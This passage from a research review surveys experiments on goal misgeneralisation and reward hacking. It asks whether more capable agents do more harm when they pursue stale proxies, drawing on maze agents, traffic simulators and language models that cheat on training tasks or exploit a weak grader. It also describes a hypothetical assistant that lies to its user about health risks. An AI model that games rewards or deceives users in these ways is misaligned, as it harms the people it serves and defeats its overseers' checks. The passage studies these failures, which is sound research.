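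Only the random seed determined which grid an agent came to rely on. The agents had the same architecture and training, and most kept their skill in the test mazes, so equally capable agents can learn different proxies. Some outcomes are also rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who compared one strong agent with one weak one could easily mistake luck for an effect of capability.

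The preference for colour is not general either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tends to guide newer maze agents' choices more than colour does.

### More than one target in one agent

The network that Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun has two outputs. The *actor* chooses the next move. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether a move was better or worse than expected. If the network had one goal, the critic's estimate should be highest at the place the actor steers the agent toward.

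Langosco and colleagues first checked what the critic responds to, using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to it. The critic had learned to predict reward from the place where the coin used to be.

The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. An agent that followed this estimate would stop at the wall, or turn back after passing through it. Instead, the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but the critic had learned to favour the wall and the actor had learned to move right. Langosco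 and colleagues call the actor's target a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy."

The CoinRun agent differs from the planner that Ngo and colleagues imagined, whose reward predictor guides its choices. The CoinRun agent's critic does not affect its moves once training is over, so a more accurate critic at that point would not change its behavior. Langosco and colleagues also say that their experiments do not demonstrate a mesa-optimizer. A habit of pressing right explains the result at the permeable wall about as well as a desire to be as far right as possible.

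Mini and colleagues found traces of two targets, the cheese and the corner, inside the maze agent as well. About halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels that track the position of the cheese. When they changed one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer by hand, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding place in the maze. They also measured how the network's activity differs between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse more likely to. A similar adjustment made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which it pursues.

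This makes the strict form of the claim about capability hard to test, because it is unclear what "the same learned goal" would mean for the maze agent. A larger network might be as good as a smaller one at reaching either the corner or the cheese, but switch between them at a different distance. Its true score after the shift would then change even though its skill had not. An experimenter would have to measure how the agent balances the two targets separately from how well it reaches each one.

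### Agent or device

To tell goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, Langosco and colleagues adapted a test that compares two explanations of a path τ. Under one explanation, an *agent* that heads for some goal produced the path. Under the other, the path came from a *device*, which follows a fixed rule that links what it observes to its next move. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over all the goals or rules that it allows:

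p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices d

The weights η(R) and η(d) give the plausibility of each goal R and each rule d before anyone looks at the path. By this definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it gets low true reward in the new environment and p_agt is on average greater than p_dev over the paths it takes there.

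The test of the definition used a 20 by 20 grid in which every accessible square was a possible goal. A device could observe only whether the square in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Both kinds of policy could make some random moves. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that an agent produced it |
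|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, random moves until the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test sorts all four correctly. The path to the old place counts as the work of an agent, and as goal misgeneralisation because its reward is low. The random wandering counts as a capability failure. But Langosco and colleagues generated these paths from fixed recipes that imitate each kind of behaviour, and did not apply the test to the trained agents from CoinRun or the mazes. They acknowledge that it is generally hard to choose sensible weights for the possible goals, that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments, and that systems of several agents do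 not fit the scheme.

The devices that the grid test allows include the rule "move right whatever is ahead", which would explain a straight run to the right at least as simply as a goal at the end of the row. The CoinRun agent also dodges enemies, but a slightly richer rule could include dodging. Whether the test would classify it as an agent therefore probably also depends on which rules the researchers allow and how much weight they give them.

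### Skill, wandering and training time

Langosco and colleagues did not vary capability. They used one network architecture throughout and normally trained for the same 200 million steps. Shah and colleagues ended their paper by asking for research on how goal misgeneralisation changes with scale. No later study of CoinRun or these mazes appears to have varied network size or how far ahead the agent plans.

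The comparison by Armstrong and colleagues comes closest to a test of execution skill, although they did not intend it as one. Their script and their trained agent both head right, but the trained agent does so more skilfully. After the change, the trained agent still collected slightly more coins than the script, 59% against 56%. The model in the previous section predicts this result when a proxy weakens without reversing, because running right still takes an agent past many of the coins. The comparison is limited because the script is not a trained agent. Armstrong and colleagues also give no scores for levels with the coin at the end, so we can't tell whose score dropped more.

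CoinRun is also a poor test for harm. The lowest possible score is zero, which an agent can get by standing still, so running skilfully to the wrong place can't be worse than doing nothing. Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable agent with a wrong goal could reach "arbitrarily bad states", but their experiments couldn't show this, so their warning rests on theory, particularly the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

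The cheese maze could in principle show a stronger agent doing worse than a weaker one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report that in their small mazes even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the two objects before time runs out, after 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent. If a maze contained only cheese, in a random place, a mouse that walked straight to the empty corner and stayed there would find the cheese only if it lay on the way. A mouse that wandered for hundreds of steps would probably find it eventually. The less capable mouse might therefore do better in a small maze, though in a large one it would run out of time. None of these papers reports that comparison, which would be easy to make.

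*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at training time. It used a cheese maze without inner walls, simplified from the one in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 2025). The cheese lay in the top left corner in some training levels and at a random spot on the 11-by-11 floor in the rest. The researchers set the share of random levels at 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%, and also varied how strongly the reward favoured short routes. They trained 14 or 15 agents in each of the twelve combinations and tracked how their policies changed during training.

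The agents improved in sudden steps with long plateaus between them. Early in training, an agent moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. Many agents then reached a second stage, in which they took a short route to the corner and passed through the cheese if it lay on such a route, as it does in about 29% of levels when the cheese is placed randomly. In the third and final stage, they went directly to the cheese. With some settings, agents skipped the second stage. Elliott and colleagues also estimated the complexity of each policy, using a measure that depends on how much the network's weights can change before its performance suffers. For one combination of settings, average complexity rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

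More training therefore moved these agents away from the corner and towards the intended goal, the opposite of what the claim about capability would suggest. But this was an improvement in goal learning, made possible because at least 40% of the training levels had the cheese in a random place. An agent that kept going to the corner lost reward throughout training, so it was not facing a new situation. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues on what happens when the cheese is always in the corner. The agent then learns to seek only the corner, and because this already earns the highest possible reward, longer training does not push it to change.

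## Keys and chests, and following the wrong guide

Whether skill makes an outdated target worse depends partly on what the agent loses by pursuing it after the change. In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, an agent that went to the old place earned nothing. In other experiments, pursuing the outdated target wasted the agent's time, lost it points or used up what it needed for later rewards.

### Keys that open nothing

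Langosco and colleagues also built a maze of keys and chests, an environment Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. An agent picks up a key by walking over it. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

Keys were scarcer than chests in training, so an agent could do well by heading from key to key and opening chests along the way. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to seek keys partly because it picked up keys more often than it opened chests.

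In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys could not open anything. Sometimes it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

A made-up example shows how much the detour reduces the agent's reward. Suppose a maze has 4 chests and 8 keys, and the agent needs s steps to get from any object to the next. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, so a chest opened after t steps is worth 0.99^t. An agent that uses each key straight away opens chests after 2s, 4s, 6s and 8s steps, and then stops. An agent that collects all the keys first opens them after 9s, 10s, 11s and 12s steps.

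| Steps between objects (s) | Use each key at once | Collect all keys first | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.62 | 3.24 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 3.13 | 2.36 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 1.40 | 1.08 |

A faster agent needs fewer steps, so a smaller s means more execution skill. A faster agent earns more with the wrong target, and also loses less compared with having the right one. This loss grows with s up to about 15, then shrinks because slower agents earn little with either target.

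If the training mazes had 8 chests and 4 keys, an agent that used each key immediately would have earned the same in training as in the second column. The last column then also shows that agent's drop from training. So the faster agent here has both the higher level and the smaller drop, whereas in the earlier model of choosing among n options, the drop always grew with n.

A time limit makes speed even more valuable. If the attempt ends after 60 steps, an agent that collects all the keys first still opens all four chests when s = 5, but when s = 10 it ends with six keys and no open chests.

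The real agent probably left shut some chests that it could have opened, as well as losing time. Langosco and colleagues trained it with a discount of 0.999 per step, and at that rate the detour in the example lowers the return of an agent with s = 5 by only about 0.11 out of 3.90. Yet the real agent's average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training. Detours alone would not explain that drop unless the test mazes had fewer chests that it could open.

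*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* repeats the experiment in a way that removes this doubt. Its ordinary training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and its test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent can open at most three chests in either kind. Agents given standard training still did poorly in the test mazes, while scoring well on the proxy there, until about 10% of the training mazes had many keys. Neither experiment varied how quickly the agents moved between objects, so the benefit of speed remains a prediction.

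### A guide who goes wrong

An agent can also lose points each time it reaches an outdated target. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by the Cultural General Intelligence Team, describes an agent that learns routes by watching others. It moves through a simulated landscape with hills and obstacles, where it has to visit coloured spheres repeatedly in a certain order. The order changes between attempts, and the agent isn't told what it is. It gains 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 for entering a wrong one, except that the first sphere it enters always earns a point. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

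During training, a scripted expert that had access to the order was often present but sometimes vanished. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the route. It received no reward for following, but its network was also trained to predict the expert's position, which taught it to pay attention to the expert.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues tested this agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that always goes to an incorrect sphere next. The agent navigated as skilfully as before, but it followed its partner and kept incurring penalties. It ended with a significantly negative score, whereas an agent that acted randomly or did nothing would usually score 0 or 1. The agent could have detected the problem, because its inputs include its past reward.

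Under the scoring rules, an agent that is better at following loses more points when its guide is wrong. An agent that follows the expert to k spheres earns k points. If it follows the anti-expert instead, it gains a point for the first sphere and loses one for each of the others, for a total of 2 − k. Suppose a clumsy follower reaches 5 spheres in an attempt and a skilled one reaches 20. They earn 5 and 20 points with the expert, and −3 and −18 with the anti-expert. The skilled follower's score drops further, by 38 points rather than 8, and ends up lower. This is the case in which the correlation between proxy and true reward turns negative after the change.

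Memory can add to the damage. In one of the team's tests, the expert switched to a wrong route halfway through, and the agent kept following. In another, the expert showed a wrong route from the start and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating the route alone. A version trained without the vanishing expert couldn't keep up a route by itself, so it would presumably have stopped losing points soon after the expert left.

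Shah and colleagues compared one trained agent with random and passive behaviour, which is enough to show that competent pursuit of a stale proxy can be worse than incompetence. They did not compare a better follower with a worse one. The scoring rules imply that the loss grows steadily with skill, but nobody has measured this.

It is also debatable how far the agent's goal was to blame. Shah and colleagues require that an agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning it could learn the task quickly with a little tuning. But the team found its agent could not solve the task without a guide. Finding the order by trial and error may have been beyond it, which would make this partly a capability failure. Still, the agent could surely have stood still, which would have earned a better score.

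More training can remove the reliance on the guide, at least in an easy world. The team measured this reliance as

½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score. The three values of A are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole attempt, is absent throughout, or leaves halfway. An agent that only follows the expert, and scores nothing alone, gets 0.75. One that also remembers the route perfectly gets 1, and one that makes no use of the expert gets 0.

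In a small, flat world with four spheres, this measure rose to 0.75 during training and then to nearly 1. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to work out the order by experiment. An anti-expert would probably do little harm to such an agent, though the team doesn't report that test.

The team's best agent never reached this stage. Its training made the tasks harder whenever the measure rose above a threshold, so it always had something to learn from the expert. It could cope with rough terrain, obstacles and larger worlds, but it still relied on its guide. Greater capability therefore came with less reliance only in the training run where the tasks did not stay too hard to solve alone. As a remedy, the team suggests training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns whom to follow.

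### Cutting down the last tree

In both of these experiments, the researchers changed the environment. Shah and colleagues also built a small world that the agent itself changes as it gets better at its task. The agent moves on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees and earns 1 point for each tree it chops. The agent never stops learning and the world never resets, so there is no separate test. The distribution shift is between everything the agent has experienced so far and what it encounters next.

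New trees grow more slowly when fewer are left. With n trees standing, the probability of a new one is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 · log(1 + n)/log 11)

The regrowth rate is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.17 with three, 0.09 with one and one in a million with none. Overcutting therefore slows regrowth only moderately until the last tree is gone, when it nearly stops. The best policy is to cut less when trees are scarce.

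Shah and colleagues follow one randomly chosen run on 256 copies of the grid and report the same pattern in other runs. They also measure how strongly the agent pursues trees, on a scale where 0 roughly matches a random policy and 1 matches a policy that always chops as fast as possible.

At first the agent moves at random and seldom chops anything, so most grids keep all ten trees. As it learns to chop, its reward rises and the number of trees falls. It still goes for trees when only one to three are left, so most grids end up bare and the agent gets almost no reward for a long time. It then learns to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and its reward recover. By the end, it shows almost no interest in trees when six or fewer are standing and a strong interest when there are seven or more, and the grids usually hold six to nine trees.

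Until shortly before the collapse, chopping faster had always increased the agent's reward, because it was too clumsy to endanger the forest. Its training therefore didn't distinguish "chop as fast as possible" from "chop sustainably." As the agent grew more skilled, it created the conditions in which the two differ, much as the optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model makes its own proxy stale. On a bare grid, even a perfect woodcutter gets only about one tree per million steps, so for a time the skilled agent did worse than a random one in a full forest.

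The agent hadn't finished learning, since nothing had yet taught it that trees could run out. The failure was still real, and stale proxies in general involve this kind of incomplete learning. The agent's later recovery under the same reward shows that the reward itself favoured restraint.

Continued learning repaired the policy only because the forest could grow back. With all 256 grids bare, a new tree would appear somewhere about once every 3,900 steps, giving the agent a little to learn from. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and never recovered.

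Success also changes the environment in their monster world, though less drastically. An agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on attempts of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around, and tested them on attempts of 200 steps. In the longer attempts, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early on. The agents trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields and picked up fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Training on 100 steps was enough to avoid the problem because it included periods without monsters.

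The agents still sought shields once the monsters were gone, though they did not always prefer them to apples. They had eaten some apples during training and had never received a reward for a shield, so they had the right information. But the reward had not penalised them enough for collecting shields.

### Two language models and a flight booker

The remaining examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* involve no game. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns. In each one, the computer asked for the two values and then gave the answer. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when a sum had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it tended to ask one needless question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was.

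The other language model, InstructGPT, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the reward itself may have favoured such advice. Shah and colleagues therefore list it only as a possible case.

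Their flight-booking assistant, a toy example without a neural network, shows a reversed ranking most clearly. Alice cares most about avoiding stopovers, but she also prefers cheap flights and daytime flights. The assistant looks for weights on these three features that explain her past bookings. In both bookings she chose a non-stop night flight, and every flight she turned down had a stopover. The assistant can therefore learn from her choices that she dislikes stopovers, but it can learn very little about her other preferences. It happens to choose weights that favour expensive night flights, and these fit the bookings perfectly.

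The assistant books well as long as the flights differ mainly in whether they have a stopover. Among non-stop flights, however, it gives higher scores to more expensive and darker ones, which satisfy Alice less. An assistant that compares more non-stop flights will therefore tend to choose a worse one for her. The damage here comes from searching through more options, whereas with the anti-expert it came from the agent's skill at execution.

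### Delaying, useless and harmful proxies

These cases differ in how reaching the outdated target affects the true score. A *delaying* proxy takes up time but leaves the intended goal within reach, as when an agent collects spare keys before it opens the chests. A more skilful agent usually does better here because it finishes the detour sooner. A *useless* proxy, such as the empty corner of a cheese maze, adds nothing to the score, so an agent that pursues only that target scores the same however fast it gets there. A *harmful* proxy lowers the true score each time the agent reaches it, as when an agent follows the anti-expert. As in the earlier model, only a harmful proxy gives a direct reason to prefer a less skilful agent with the same target.

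The same proxy can move from one group to another. In the example, with a limit of 60 steps, collecting all the keys first only delays the fast agent but leaves the slow one with nothing. Being faster would not have helped the agent that chased the keys in its own inventory, because it could never reach them.

A proxy that is only a nuisance in a weak agent can be dangerous in a more skilled one. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings in restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call, but the assistant persuades her to risk her health by going out, falsely claiming that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. A less persuasive assistant with the same target would suggest a restaurant and then book the call when she refused, wasting about a minute of her time. This hypothetical example shows why we may put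 a proxy in the wrong group if we test it on a weak agent.

Comparing an agent with the best possible policy does not separate these groups. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measures failure by *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected return and the best achievable one. An agent that wanders off and earns 0 when the best possible score is 10 has a regret of 10. So does an agent that earns −5 when the best possible score is 5. The first agent did no worse than one that does nothing, while the second did damage. To detect a harmful proxy, an experimenter also needs the score of an agent that does nothing.

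## Simulations that vary the agent's capability

None of the experiments with games and mazes deliberately varied the agents' capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did so in an early systematic test, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They gave agents of different capability the same flawed reward and measured how well each did by the true reward. The training reward itself was wrong, so this was a test of reward misspecification, not of a learned proxy going stale. But it shows what can happen when agents get better at pursuing an unintended goal.

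Pan and colleagues tested agents in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic simulator, it tightens or relaxes a city's social-distancing rules. In the third, it gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and in the fourth, it flies a plane up a river in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

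| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward falls as networks grow | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
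| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this change a "phase transition".

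### Cars that never merge

The clearest case is the traffic merge with average speed as the proxy. Cars on a ramp join a busy highway, and the policy sets the acceleration of the self-driving cars. The designers want short commutes, and average speed seems a reasonable proxy because faster traffic usually gets people home sooner.

Small networks learn to merge the self-driving cars onto the highway, which slows the traffic there slightly. Larger networks stop the self-driving cars on the ramp and never merge them, which leaves the people on the ramp stuck. Average speed still rises, because the highway traffic no longer has to slow down and greatly outnumbers the traffic on the ramp.

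Some made-up figures show how average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. Suppose 45 cars are on the highway and 5 on the ramp, and each has 2 kilometres to go. If the ramp cars merge, everyone drives at 20 metres per second and arrives after 100 seconds. If they stop, the highway cars drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 80 seconds. Average speed rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second. But once the ramp cars have waited 280 seconds, the average commute has reached 100 seconds, and it keeps growing. If they wait ten minutes, it is at least 132 seconds.

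Stopping a car lowers the total speed by at most that car's own speed, and small gains by many other cars can make up for this loss. But the stopped car's journey time can increase without limit.

The same example suggests why the change might be sudden. Suppose blocking the ramp takes skill, and a clumsy attempt disrupts traffic so much that average speed is only 19. As agents become more skilful, the speed they can get by blocking rises smoothly towards 22.5. An agent that picks the faster strategy switches from merging to blocking when that speed passes 20. The proxy score hardly changes at that point, so someone who watched only that score would not notice that the cars on the ramp had stopped arriving.

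Pan and colleagues worry about sudden changes in behaviour as networks get larger, because a designer who had tested only smaller networks would have little warning. They propose a task for detecting the resulting policies automatically. However, they trained only certain sizes of network, and the change could be more gradual at sizes in between.

Designers may get some warning of reward hacking if it has already occurred in earlier training runs. *SimHack* (2026) describes a method that learns from reference runs how hacking develops and predicts when it will begin under a different training recipe. The predictions carried over to other model sizes and learning rates, and the method correctly ranked the recipes by how early hacking began. It wouldn't help a designer whose small networks had all learned to merge, because those runs would contain no hacking to learn from.

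### Which reward is the true one

In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept intensive care use and the average severity of restrictions low, so the networks scored well on a proxy that covered only health and the economy. They scored worse on the true reward because it also included the political damage from restricting people before many were visibly ill.

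In the diabetes simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, including expected hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and the total cost went up. Pan and colleagues have in mind a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Many people would still prefer the larger network's treatment, so this is a weak example of a stronger agent doing harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) later reused the simulator but swapped the rewards, treating health as the true one.

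The count of five therefore depends partly on what the researchers chose as the true reward. The traffic merge example is more convincing because few people would accept leaving drivers on a ramp indefinitely.

### When better pilots score higher

In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, which players normally raise by shooting things. One proxy rewarded a "pacifist" run, in which the plane stayed alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less, but they also steered better and survived much longer. Their scores went up because the game also gives points for passing checkpoints.

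A pilot who earns half as many points per minute but flies three times as long scores 50% more. The agents' main way to raise the proxy was to fly well, which also raised the score.

Some agents earned a high pacifist reward another way, by using a simulator bug to hold the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued. A plane held there passes no checkpoints, so the true reward would probably have fallen in this case too if larger networks had consistently found and used the bug.

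Four of the nine proxies contained the right terms but gave one of them too little weight. The true reward fell with only one of these, the proxy that underpenalised lane changes. It fell with four of the five proxies that left something out, used a different measure or covered only part of the road. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the harm is to whatever the proxy omits, because an agent still has some reason to protect a term with a reduced weight. With only nine cases, though, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in six.

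A better explanation is whether the agent can find a strategy that sacrifices the intended goal but scores higher on the proxy than pursuing that goal would. In the made-up traffic example, blocking the ramp gives a higher average speed than merging only if fewer than a fifth of the cars are on the ramp. With more cars there, merging would give the higher average speed, so getting better at raising it would not lead a larger network to block the ramp. The same proxy could belong to either group, depending on the traffic.

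*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on small language models that could cheat on their training tasks. When the researchers made the tasks easier, Phi-4-mini stopped returning to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them correctly, still went back to it. The researchers then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training update. The tighter the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. Being good at the intended task can therefore protect against a flawed reward, because an agent that earns enough reward by doing the task gains less by cheating.

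### Training time, precision and better information

A larger network isn't always a more capable agent, so Pan and colleagues also tried three other measures, each in one simulator.

They varied training time in Riverraid, using the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight. As training continued, the true reward rose and then fell. This proxy is one of the four that show no fall in true reward in the table, which compares network sizes. So a proxy that seems safe when networks get larger may still lower the true reward when training gets longer.

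In the traffic simulator, agents whose chosen accelerations were rounded to finer steps did worse on the true reward than agents with coarser control, but about the same on the proxy. In the pandemic simulator, a higher rate of random testing gave the agent better information about infections. The true reward fell slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy.

These last two results are weaker evidence for the claim about capability. If the better-equipped agents didn't score higher on the proxy, they may not have been pursuing it more effectively. Two strategies might score about equally on the proxy, and finer control might have led training to the one with the lower true reward.

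*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows how easily such cases can mislead an observer. In its small grid world, an agent learned to enter a pit that gave a reward of 5, although the best policy for that reward was to avoid the pit. The agent had learned a convenient shortcut, which better optimisation would have corrected. The researchers then raised the pit's reward to 20, well above the 7.774 threshold at which entering it became the best policy. The agent learned to enter the pit in all ten training runs, and better optimisation couldn't help because this was already the best policy. The two agents behaved alike, and the researchers had at first mistaken the shortcut for reward hacking.

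They could distinguish the cases because they could calculate the best policy exactly, which isn't practical in a large traffic simulator. There, the main evidence that larger networks blocked the ramp because they optimised better is that their proxy scores rose as their true scores fell.

Even there, the agents were trained on the same reward but may have learned different goals. A small network might have learned to join the highway, while a large one learned to keep it clear. The rounding experiment has the same problem if agents with coarse controls learn different strategies in training. A cleaner test would take one trained network that blocks the ramp and make its control of the cars less precise without changing its weights. If more cars then got through and commutes became shorter, the network's execution skill would have been the cause of the longer commutes.

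### Correlations and random seeds

Pan and colleagues tested whether the true reward falls only when the proxy was bad to begin with. They measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes of each policy, using policies from very early in training and those with the highest proxy scores. The correlation was negative only for the traffic merge with average speed as the proxy. In the other cases they checked, stronger agents did worse even though the correlation was positive.

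The correlations are imprecise. With 30 episodes, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.73. Each correlation is also calculated across episodes of a single policy. When traffic is light, almost any policy will have both higher speeds and shorter commutes, so the correlation can be positive whatever the policy does at the ramp. Predicting whether a larger network will do harm requires knowing how the two rewards are related across different policies.

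Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation between average speed and commute time under an ordinary driving policy, based on a common model of human drivers. Even in the merge, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. The correlation broke down when they trained an agent to maximise speed, because the agent created situations that were very rare in ordinary driving, such as a car stopping on a ramp indefinitely.

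This is as close as the traffic experiment comes to a stale proxy, but here training continued to reward speed in the new situations.

A formula from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, shows how a proxy with a strong positive correlation can still do harm. Let r be the correlation under the ordinary policy, and let P be how far a new policy raises the average proxy reward, in standard deviations. The true reward, also in standard deviations, then rises by at least

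r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²)

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the ordinary ones. The first term is the same as in the model of choosing the best of n options, and the second accounts for the worst error the correlation permits.

Suppose that r is 0.9 and the new policy raises the proxy by three standard deviations. If the policy stays within situations that made up 5% of ordinary driving and keeps their relative frequencies the same, χ² is 19 and the true reward must rise by at least 1.3 standard deviations. If those situations made up only 2% of ordinary driving, χ² is 49 and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. It also gives no guarantee for a policy that enters situations the ordinary policy never reaches.

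A bigger weakness of the original study is that Pan and colleagues don't state how many networks they trained at each size. They averaged scores over 5 episodes in the traffic simulator and 32 in the pandemic one, which makes the measurement of a given network more precise but doesn't show whether another network of the same size, trained with a different random seed, would behave the same way.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end very differently. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten such runs of a code-writing model, of which seven ended in reward hacking, two collapsed and one stayed honest. Suppose that 70% of runs end in hacking regardless of network size. A comparison of one small and one large network would then find hacking only in the large one 21% of the time. With one run at each of six sizes, there would be about a 9% chance of finding hacking in every network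 above some size and in none below it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain all four sudden changes among the nine proxies, but it could explain any one of them.

### Repeating the experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with five seeds each. They compared an ordinary policy with policies trained on the proxy, either alone or with a penalty for behaving differently from the ordinary policy. The table gives the median true reward, using the best kind and strength of penalty for each simulator. Values closer to zero are better.

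| Simulator | Ordinary policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In all three simulators, training on the proxy alone gave much worse results than keeping the ordinary policy. The traffic result varied little between seeds (standard deviation 3.53), so the poor performance there wasn't due to one unlucky run.

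The penalty also controls search pressure. Moderate optimisation of the proxy beat the ordinary policy, although only slightly in the pandemic simulator, while unrestricted optimisation did far worse. Karwowski and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their smaller environments. However, the table shows the penalties that turned out best by the true reward, which a designer usually can't measure. Laidlaw and colleagues did not vary network size, so their results confirm that these proxies can do harm but don't show whether larger networks do more of it.

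Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide further evidence on training time. They repaired the proxies by learning a correction from simulated judgements, based on the true reward, about which of two episodes was better. They then trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, performance on the true reward stayed the same or improved. In the diabetes simulator it eventually got worse, presumably because the repaired reward still had errors that the agents could exploit.

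The closest recent parallel to the comparison of network sizes is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained language models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. A weak language model graded all their answers against lists of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models regraded them. The three trained models ended with similar scores from the weak grader, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel. As training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak grader had newly credited, and the share grew at a comparable rate at every size. Larger models were therefore about as prone as smaller ones to exploit the weak grader's mistakes, but they gave better answers overall.

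*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models, but the hacking rate was still 11.9% in its best setup, which combined a 32-billion-parameter model, an improved reward and clean data.

Neither result contradicts the traffic merge finding. Pan and colleagues' networks had to learn to drive from the flawed reward alone. A larger language model starts this training with more medical knowledge than a smaller one, so it can give a better answer even while it learns to exploit the grader.

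## Reward models that lose accuracy as a policy moves away from their training data

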